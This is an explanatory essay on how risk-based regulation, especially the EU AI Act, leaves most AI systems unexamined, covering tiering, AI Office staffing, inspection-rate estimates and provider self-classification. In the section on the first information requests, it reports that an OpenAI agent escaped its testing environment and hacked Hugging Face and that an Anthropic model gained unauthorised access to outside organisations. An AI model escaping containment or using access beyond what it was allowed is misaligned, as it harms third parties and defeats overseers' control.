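# Regulatory triage and the AI systems that go unexamined

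## What is regulatory triage, and which AI systems go unexamined?

In regulatory triage, an authority chooses which firms, products or systems to scrutinise because it cannot scrutinise them all. The word "triage" comes from medicine, where staff in a crowded emergency room choose whom to treat first. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have little choice but to work this way, because companies can put AI into almost any product, from spam filters to surgical robots. Regulators will never inspect most of these systems.

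The shortage is much older than AI. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) treats it as normal for regulators, who have too many rules to enforce all of them in every firm all the time. This is partly because a legislature writes a rule once and it binds every firm from then on, while officials have to check compliance one firm at a time, and check again later. Officials have therefore always chosen what to check, often without admitting it and sometimes on poor grounds. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, Julia Black recalls a legal services regulator that studied its own inspections and found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms by the seaside.

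Risk-based regulation is an attempt to make this selection openly by allocating rules and inspections according to risk scores, which usually combine the likelihood of a harm with its impact. A uniform regime might inspect every premises once a year, while a risk-based one might inspect some every six months, some yearly and others every two years. Uniform rules are clear and easy to write, but they apply to firms that pose no real danger and can miss others that do.

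Black says the method works at two levels. Legislators designing a regime decide where to draw the regulatory perimeter, the limit of what a regulator may supervise, and how heavy the duties inside it should be. Once the regime is running, officials decide where inside the perimeter to send their inspectors. Opponents object that some firms get off lightly and that officials gain too much discretion. Black answers that officials short of resources will set priorities anyway, so they may as well do so coherently and openly. That is a good defence of having a ranking, but it doesn't show that any particular ranking is right.

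### The parts of a risk-based framework

Britain fully adopted the method, at least on paper. The government's 2005 Hampton Review recommended it for all regulators, and a statutory duty to use it followed. Agencies elsewhere copied one another's models. No two frameworks are identical, but Black and Baldwin find the same five elements in all of them.

A regulator starts from the risks of harm it exists to prevent, rather than from its list of rules. A food agency, for example, wants fewer people to be poisoned, so a missing form matters only as far as it bears on that goal.

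The regulator then has to decide its risk appetite, meaning which risks it will tolerate and at what level. This is uncomfortable, because stating it amounts to admitting that some harm will happen under its supervision. In practice, politics often decides the risk appetite. Black and Baldwin use the term political risk for the danger that ministers, the media and the public will tolerate less than the regulator assumed.

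Officials then estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, considering two kinds of risk. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the business, so a chemical works has more of it than a stationery shop. Management and control risk depends on how well the firm runs itself, including its compliance record. Regulators weight the two differently. The Environment Agency for England and Wales gave management fairly little weight, while Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied the management score by three to give firms a reason to improve. Officials can estimate probabilities from past data when incidents are frequent, but they have to rely on judgement when incidents are rare or the activity is new. Black and Baldwin complain that the language of risk hides how uncertain that judgement is. Many uses of AI are too new to have a long record of incidents, so assessing them depends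 on this kind of judgement.

Officials then turn the assessment into a score or rank. Some rate risk as high, medium or low, while the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had fifteen categories. A score looks more certain than the judgement it is based on, and it usually shows risk at only one point in time. Canada's banking supervisor was unusual in making its staff record which way a firm's risk was moving, and over what period.

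The last element links resources to scores, so that inspectors, supervision and often enforcement go where scores are high. In practice, resources do not always follow the scores, and Black and Baldwin use two invented companies to show why they should not follow them blindly. Millco presents 80 units of risk, which £5,000 of enforcement work would cut to 20. Scatterco presents 90, but its managers are disorganised and it occupies many sites, so the same £5,000 would cut its risk only to 70. A regulator that always goes to the highest score would spend the money on Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk instead of 60. Officials therefore also need to estimate how each firm will respond, which they often cannot do for rare or unfamiliar risks.

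### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the same method, sorting AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before they go on sale. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems count as minimal-risk and carry no duties. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* gives video games and spam filters as examples.

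Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The duties depend on what the model can do, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, and the most capable models carry extra duties. The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, while national authorities handle systems, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

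The Act takes effect in stages. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025 and the ninth since 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most of the transparency duties since August 2026. The high-risk duties apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards firms were supposed to follow were late.

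### How a system goes unexamined

An AI system goes unexamined when no regulator inspects it. This can happen because the law does not cover the system, because the law covers it but rates it low-risk, or because the law rates it high-risk but no regulator gets to it.

A phone app that uses AI to track its owner's sleep and suggest a better bedtime falls outside US medical device law, because in 2016 Congress removed software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the legal definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, goes further in *General Wellness* (2026). It "does not intend to examine" low-risk wellness products even to find out whether they are devices, and it warns that a product's inclusion under this policy does not prove that it is safe or that it works. To decide whether a product is low-risk, the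 FDA considers whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without special controls. These are sensible criteria for one product and the people near it, but they don't cover how many people rely on the product or what other software uses its output.

The EU AI Act's scope is limited too. *Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a deployer (the Act's term for whoever puts a system to use). It also excludes free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to a transparency duty.

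The law covers some unexamined systems but rates them low-risk. A spam filter, for example, meets the Act's definition of an AI system, but its maker has no obligations to the regulator. This low-risk tier is very large. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the share of AI systems with no requirements at 85%. Officials made that guess while preparing the 2021 proposal, before chatbots came into wide use, and nobody has since replaced it with a count. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk‐based regulation aims low*, observe that low-risk firms and activities tend to form the bulk of any regulated population. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) likewise says in *Risk levels* that the great majority of AI applications present no particular risk, including personalised product suggestions and customer service chatbots.

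The software that a mid-sized employer uses to sort CVs can go unexamined even though the law rates it high-risk. The EU Act puts it in the high-risk level, but the duties do not start until December 2027, and even then an official has to find the system before anyone can examine it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list showed them for eight of the 27 member states. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the first law of its kind in the world. The audits measure whether a tool's results differ by race and gender, but if an employer ignores the requirement, its tool stays unexamined until the city checks.

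The distinction matters because a gap in the perimeter needs new legislation, a wrong rating needs correcting, and a system that nobody reaches needs more inspectors or better-targeted ones. The same product can also move from one part of the group to another. High-risk systems that were already on the EU market before a cut-off date come under the Act only if someone significantly modifies them, with a later date for those that public authorities use. An old CV-sorter may therefore not be covered by the Act while a newer, nearly identical one is. Data protection, consumer and discrimination law still apply to unexamined systems, though they are usually enforced only after somebody has noticed a harm and complained.

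### When small risks might add up

Regulators can reasonably leave low-scoring systems alone if their risks are independent of one another. The best-known case where risks were not independent is in finance. Black and Baldwin wrote their 2010 article after the banking crisis of 2007–9, which had badly damaged the reputation of Britain's risk-based supervisors. They conclude, among other lessons, that supervisors had assessed risk firm by firm and also needed to examine risks across the whole financial system, including each institution's effect on the others.

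That firm-by-firm view leaves out systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails because of links or similarities among its parts. Banks that each look sound can still fail together if they all hold the same assets and try to sell them in the same week. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is narrower and covers only risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The financial sense is the one that matters for the unexamined group. If ten thousand minimal-risk products failed on the same morning because they shared a small, unremarkable model, that would be a systemic failure in the financial sense, but the Act's definition would not cover it.

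Composition means combining separate AI systems so that together they have effects that none has alone. Two shops' pricing programs, each harmless by itself, may react to one another until both shops charge more than either owner intended. The Act comes close to this idea once, in defining foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps towards a goal. An agent asked to arrange a trip searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays. Agents can form an agent chain by passing tasks, data or permissions to one another. The 68 terms defined in Article 3 do not include "AI agent".

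Serious risk could concentrate in the unexamined group through sheer numbers, composition or agent chains, and Black gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. She notes that low risks could together have a reasonably high impact over time, and that an industry's reliance on a few suppliers can itself become a source of systemic risk. Her example is cloud computing, and she thinks general-purpose AI models may well become another. These are cautious remarks from an experienced observer, and she offers no measurements.

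Any measurement would have to compare the harm from unexamined systems with the harm from the systems that regulators do examine. A group that contains most AI systems will cause a good deal of harm in any case, so a large total proves little. An inspector deciding where to go next also needs to know how much harm a visit would prevent in each place. The argument from numbers would gain support from records in which frequent small damage adds up to more than rare large damage. The argument from composition would gain support from harm caused by systems that each passed their own tests, or from correlated failure, where many systems fail at once because they share a model, data or design. The argument from agent chains would gain support from harm that appears when agents hand work to one another and that testers miss when they examine each agent alone.

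The claim would lose support if small harms mostly stayed small, occurred independently of one another, and users or ordinary lawsuits could correct them. It would lose more support if serious incidents kept coming from systems that regulators already rate high-risk, or from the few most capable models, because triage would then be directing inspectors to roughly the right systems. The best test would be to examine a random sample of low-rated systems as closely as the high-rated ones, since inspecting only high-rated systems reveals almost nothing about the rest. A lack of reported incidents among unexamined systems is much weaker evidence, because the Act does not require makers of minimal-risk systems to look for incidents or report those they find.

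## How many AI systems can regulators examine?

Examining a random sample of low-rated systems would take inspectors, and the EU has few. The European Commission enforces its part of the AI Act through the AI Office, a department it created in 2024. One of the Office's two most relevant units covers regulation and compliance, and the other covers how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) put the two units' combined staff at 71 when enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

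### The people in Brussels

Reports of the safety unit's size differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July, which would leave 35 in the compliance unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times article from late September, gives about 40. The counts may treat contractors or unfilled posts differently.

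More staff are coming, but slowly. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 extra staff would monitor AI companies. Forkast (2026) described about 40 contract posts for technologists, lawyers and operations staff, with applications closing on 8 September. These are probably the same posts, and Politis says the Commission expects them to become available during 2027. The existing 71 staff will therefore do most of the first year's enforcement. The two units would reach about 110 people only if nobody left, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the Office's staff had moved to its British counterpart in 2025.

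The Office can also call on outside experts. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired external specialists, including METR, which tests AI models, to help officials spot signs that a model might evade human oversight. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises both the Office and the national authorities.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand its team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, in an open letter that AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) summarised in September. In late 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for more than 200 people to work on the AI rules. He counted about 85 staff in the whole AI Office, some 30 of them assigned to the AI Act, against more than 150 at Britain's AI Safety Institute, and concluded that Britain had five times the EU's capacity. That ratio compares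 the institute's entire staff with only the 30 or so people assigned to the Act. Compared with all 85, the institute had less than twice as many staff, and the Office has since grown past 140.

Funding followed a similar pattern in 2025. Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, compared the Office's €46.5 million with the British institute's initial £100 million. But the institute studies and tests advanced models and has no AI law to enforce, so it does not have to pursue thousands of ordinary companies. In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). It would bring the American system closer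 to the EU's, but it has not become law.

### Which rules officials can enforce

Staff numbers matter only for rules that officials are already allowed to enforce. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), except the extra time for older systems, which Politis reports. The AI Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk rules, also added the newest ban.

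| Rules | Enforceable from | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| The eight original bans, such as social scoring | 2 August 2026 | National authorities and AI Office |
| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026, with labelling by older systems due by 2 December 2026 | National authorities and AI Office |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | National authorities and AI Office |
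| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Mainly national authorities |
| High-risk AI inside products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |

National authorities and the AI Office divide supervision according to who made the system. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the company that built it also trained the underlying model, while the national authority supervises one that, say, a travel agency runs on another company's model. The AI Office also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that EU institutions use.

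Until the high-risk rules start, the inspection rate under them is zero, however many inspectors a country hires.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent model providers a letter headed "Simple request for information". That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Mills dates the letters to 1 September, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

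Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission left out some providers because it had been talking to them closely for months. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright after failing to publish a summary of their training data or to answer informal questions.

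A company that ignores a request gets another one and then risks a fine. The Office's stronger powers include running its own evaluations of a model and requesting corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. Fines for breaking the rules on models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could in extreme cases recall a model, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls the sharpest tool in the Act. Regnier also said that "The AI Act is fully enforced", but the high-risk rules do not start for another year or more.

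He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model had separately gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

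The steps reported up to late November were all requests for information. These suit a small office because an official can send the same letter to thirty companies and leave most of the work to them. Checking the answers takes much longer, and an office that has read a company's documents has not necessarily examined its model. In November, The Future Society and other groups sent EU leaders a second open letter, which points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena adds that providers decide for themselves when they have tested enough, and that the law does not require them to disclose this as a decision.

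### National authorities

Member states oversee most AI systems. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. Marcelin notes that other authorities may do the checking in some areas, such as high-risk systems used by banks or the police. Each member state must also name a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. These bodies add to the number of people examining AI systems, though they work on the systems that companies bring to them.

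The list of national contact points was still mostly empty in March 2026. At the end of July, the Commission wrote that effective enforcement would depend on national authorities being "properly designated and adequately resourced", which suggests that some governments had not yet done their part. Governments had to report their authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and must do so every two years after that, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The next reports are therefore due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties start. If they show that an authority has too few inspectors, its government will have little time to hire and train more.

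### A worked inspection rate

A rough calculation estimates what such an authority could do in an imaginary mid-sized EU country after the high-risk duties have started. All the inputs are assumptions.

Suppose the authority has 20 inspectors, and each works 200 days a year, half on inspections and half on complaints, meetings and training. That gives 20 × 100 = 2,000 inspector-days a year for inspections. Suppose one inspection takes 20 inspector-days, because the inspector has to obtain the technical documents, test the system, hear the provider's side and write a decision that would stand up in court. The authority can finish 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 inspections a year.

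Suppose that people in the country use 20,000 distinct AI systems. If the Commission's old guess is right and 85% of them carry no duties, 3,000 have duties. A hundred inspections a year would cover 3.3% of those, or each system about once in 30 years, and the provider might update the software hundreds of times between visits. If the authority spread its inspections over all 20,000 systems, it would reach 0.5% a year, or each system once in 200 years. In practice it would inspect almost none of the 17,000 systems without duties, because an inspector could check little beyond whether the provider had rated the system correctly.

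| Assumptions | Inspections a year | Share of systems with duties | Share of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 40 inspectors, 10 days per inspection | 400 | 13.3% | 2% |
| 5 inspectors | 25 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 systems in use, 15,000 with duties | 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The number of systems is the least certain input, and it depends partly on what counts as one system. If 500 employers use the same hiring tool, an inspector may settle most questions in one visit to its maker, though not the question of how each employer uses it. Even so, the general result holds even if the inputs change a lot. To examine each of the 3,000 systems once every five years, this one country would need 120 inspectors, three-quarters of the number the think tanks want in Brussels for the whole EU.

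Model providers get far more attention because there are few of them. At the same 100 days per person, the 71 staff in the AI Office's two units have 7,100 days a year. More than 30 providers received copyright questions, and some others did not need any, so this estimate assumes 50 in all. Each provider would then get 142 days, about 200 times the two-thirds of a day for each system with duties in the imaginary country. The true gap is smaller, because the Office also supervises many of those providers' own products and a frontier model takes much longer to evaluate than a hiring tool. Still, the shortage of inspectors mainly affects the thousands of ordinary systems.

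### Reach beyond inspections

Regulators also influence companies they never inspect, so an inspection rate understates their reach. Much of this influence comes through guidance. The Commission has issued guidelines for providers of general-purpose models and on the banned practices, and draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. More than 180 organisations have signed its voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and says it now expects providers to have checked which duties apply to them and drafted the necessary documents, which they can do without an inspection.

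Deterrence works on companies that would rather not comply, and it depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. A banned practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and most other breaches up to €15 million or 3%. For a firm with a turnover of €2 million, a 3% fine is €60,000. If the inspection rate is 3.3% and every inspector finds the breach, the firm's expected fine is about €2,000 a year, which is probably less than it would cost to comply. A large company with a reputation to protect has more to lose.

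Complaints can make an examination more likely because they show officials where to look. The AI Office has opened separate channels for the public, whistleblowers and businesses that build products on other companies' models. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints because there are so few officials. It tells Czech firms that their main risk for now is being reported, rather than randomly audited. It still advises those using AI in healthcare, staff evaluation or legal work to prepare while they have time, so the Act could change their behaviour without an inspection.

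Complaints work best when people can see the harm and know whom to tell. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and the AI Office's public complaint tool covers only the providers that the office supervises. To complain about a hiring tool from another company, she would have to find her national authority. Complaints and deterrence also require a rule that someone could break. Makers of minimal-risk systems have no duties under the AI Act, so the prospect of a fine under it gives them no reason to be more careful, and their users have no breach to report.

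## How are AI systems sorted, and how often does the sorting go wrong?

Whether any rules apply to an AI system depends on how the law classifies it. In the EU, the provider (the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name) usually decides the classification itself, and no official assigns one before most products go on sale. An authority may review the provider's decision later if it has the time and a reason to.

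A provider that underrates its system's risk also avoids most of the paperwork that would show the mistake. The mistake is therefore harder to find than a fault in a system that its provider has rated high-risk, because the Act requires a technical file for high-risk systems.

### The list of high-risk uses

A provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude programs that only apply rules people wrote. The provider then checks whether an exemption applies, such as the one for military use, and whether the product does anything the Act bans.

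Some systems are then classed as high-risk because of the product they belong to. AI that is a safety component of a lift, or is itself a medical device, is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The 2026 amendments narrowed this group (the changes are marked up in the full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

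Other systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. In education, for example, it includes software that decides who gets into a university but not software that draws up the university's timetable.

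Nobody calculates a risk score for each individual system. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the EU has presented no method for calculating it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) contrasts this with aviation, where the chance of a flight control failure must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. Without such a number, a CV-ranking tool that one shop uses on 20 applicants gets the same rating as one that screens two million people a year.

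When the Commission revises the list, it does have to consider how widely people use a system, how many it could harm and whether they can realistically opt out. But it can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. If a shopping assistant with 50 million users did serious harm because of its scale, the Commission could not add it to the list, and EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

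### Providers that rate themselves out

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt its own listed system from the high-risk duties if it decides that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because the system does not materially influence a decision. The system needs to meet only one of four conditions. The examples below follow those in the Act's preamble.

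| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Removing duplicates from a pile of job applications |
| It improves the result of work that a person has already finished | Polishing the wording of a letter that an official drafted |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | Flagging exam marks that differ from a teacher's usual grading |
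| It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list | Translating documents for an asylum case |

The exception never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal traits, such as reliability or performance at work. A tool that ranks CVs will therefore nearly always stay high-risk, while one that only puts CVs into a standard format probably will not. Tools between these two are harder to classify. One that reduces each CV to three lines for a recruiter looks like preparatory work, but if the recruiter reads nothing else, the summary determines who gets an interview.

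A provider that uses the exception must write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to any national authority that asks. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty as part of the AI Omnibus. The EU's data protection bodies objected, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and the Parliament and the Council restored the duty. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that the final law keeps it but requires less information from providers. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026.

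That duty is more useful than it looks. Most unexamined systems leave no record with any authority, but officials will be able to count the self-exempted ones and check a few files. It is less clear whether they will. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, gave the Irish government a table of legal uncertainties and the bodies that could settle them. For the question of who would check these self-ratings, the table has a dash in place of a body. The Act lets a market surveillance authority re-examine a system when it has sufficient reason to think the provider rated it wrongly, but an authority with few inspectors and thousands of systems will seldom come across such a reason. A provider that misrated a system to avoid the rules can be fined.

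Providers have an interest in a lower risk classification. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which firms adjust whatever the regulator measures until the system scores low. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways for firms to reduce their duties under the Act.

Honest mistakes are likely too. In *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used a web tool that led them through the Act's questions. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble understanding the legal definitions and working out what the Act covers, and plain explanations and examples helped considerably. The study focused more on what people need to classify a system than on how often they get it wrong. A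 firm of ten people with no lawyer would probably struggle more than these participants did. The Commission's guidelines with a full set of examples, due by 2 February 2026, are still in draft.

### A line drawn in computing power

A developer cannot know everything that customers will build with a general-purpose AI model, so use is a poor basis for sorting these models. The Act sorts them by capability instead, and treats the amount of computation used in training as a sign of capability. If training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, in the Act's narrow sense of the term. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

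Suppose a modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. Ten thousand of these chips would together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 in about 29 days. Only a well-funded developer can do that by itself, which is partly why lawmakers chose 10^25.

The threshold is a presumption that can be overridden in either direction. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. Other governments set different thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses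 10^26.

The rule's great advantage is that a developer can count operations before the model exists. But computation is only a stand-in for danger, which nobody can count that way. When engineers find a more efficient way to train, a model as capable as last year's can fall below the threshold. The threshold also applies only to the model, not to what companies build with it. A thousand customer service bots may run on one heavily regulated model, and each bot's maker will still have few obligations beyond telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

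The US federal government applies no such rule to ordinary products and concentrates on a few of the most advanced models just before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its public release. The order says this is not a licence. But that same month, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement in early November, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether officials are choosing the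 right models.

### How many systems land in each tier

The Commission guessed that 85% of AI systems carry no duties and expected between 5% and 15% to be high-risk. Later attempts to sort real systems have put the high-risk share higher. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%.

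Government systems are more often high-risk. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) rated automated systems used by the government of New South Wales, Australia, against the EU's high-risk criteria. Of the 104 systems it could clearly classify under both those criteria and the state's own, 35, or about a third, would count as high-risk because of their use. Many of these are not AI as the EU defines it, so the figure isn't a direct estimate of the high-risk tier. Still, a high share makes sense, because welfare, policing and the courts make up much of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

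These percentages count systems rather than people. A recommendation engine with 30 million users and a parish council's chatbot each count as one, so a tier with 85% of systems could affect far more or far fewer than 85% of the people AI affects.

### Whether "AI" is the right filter

The New South Wales study is also the best available test of whether the boundary of AI law is in a sensible place. It draws on a survey of every state department, agency and local council, which the state's ombudsman commissioned, and on data the ombudsman's office then collected itself. From these, the researchers obtained a list of 266 named systems that help make official decisions about the public. They excluded the councils' systems and any that agencies had only planned or had already dropped, leaving 163.

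One researcher rated all 163 systems on three questions: whether the EU would class the use as high-risk, whether the state's own framework would give it "potential elevated risk", and whether it is AI under the EU's definition. The researcher spread the ratings over several weeks to reduce the influence of earlier answers. The state framework lists six warning signs, such as influencing an official decision or acting without a person to start it, and one is enough for a rating of potential elevated risk. For 113 systems, the researcher could reach a view on both elevated risk and whether the system was AI.

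| | AI under the EU definition | Not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk | 20 | 29 |
| No elevated risk | 30 | 34 |

Of the 49 systems with elevated risk, 29 (about three-fifths) fell outside the EU's definition of AI. The table also shows that 40% of the AI systems had elevated risk (20 of 50), compared with 46% of the rest (29 of 63), though the authors do not make this comparison. In this sample, an official could tell almost nothing about a system's risk from whether it met the definition.

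Many of the 29 systems follow written rules. One is a partly automated decision tree that helps Corrective Services classify prisoners, and another helps manage defendants in the state's drug court. A misclassified prisoner has the same grounds for complaint whether the system used a neural network or written rules. Simple automation has already done serious harm in Australia, where the government's Robodebt scheme used basic calculations to demand welfare repayments that many people did not owe.

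The study's ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on descriptions a few lines long. When a second rater repeated the elevated-risk question for 34 randomly chosen systems, the two raters agreed on 18, or 53%, compared with about a third expected by chance. In most of the disagreements, one rater felt unable to tell. They contradicted each other on only four systems, three of which were chatbots. The sample contains no police systems because police are outside the ombudsman's remit. The state also uses a looser definition of AI than the EU does and tells officials to include doubtful cases, so its framework may in practice catch some of the 29. The researchers don't claim that any of these systems caused harm, and the agencies may run all of them with great care.

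The EU's list and the state's warning signs classified 76 of the 104 systems (73%) the same way. Another 18 were risky only under the state's warning signs, and 10 only under the EU's list. If the state's warning signs were correct, the EU's list would miss 18 of 43 risky systems, about 42%. But neither measures actual harm, so the comparison shows how much the results depend on the criteria used, not which criteria are better.

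### What organisations do when they rate themselves

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, asked 70 Dutch public bodies about their AI in 2024. According to the Court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, those bodies reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. For more than half of the systems, the bodies had not weighed the benefits against the risks. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. For 35% of those in use, the bodies could not say whether the system was performing as hoped.

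The bodies rated most of their systems as minimal-risk. The court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, saw a problem in organisations rating their own systems, because choosing the lowest level spares them the requirements that come with the others. Bello y Villarino and colleagues noticed the same incentive in New South Wales, where officials who decide that a system contains AI create extra work for themselves and their colleagues.

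An incentive to rate systems low doesn't prove that the bodies rated them too low, and the court's published findings include no second set of ratings to compare with the bodies' own. About two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text or removing names from documents, with no direct effect on the public, so many of the minimal ratings were probably correct. The answers date from the year the AI Act became law, and Dutch bodies have had two more years to prepare.

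New York City's law on hiring tools lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score and then read the CV can decide that the law does not apply, and does not have to record or publish that decision.

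For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits that the law requires. They found audits for 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the notice that tells applicants about the tool for 13. The missing audits do not prove that anyone broke the law, because an employer without one may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the rules. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation the paper calls "null compliance."

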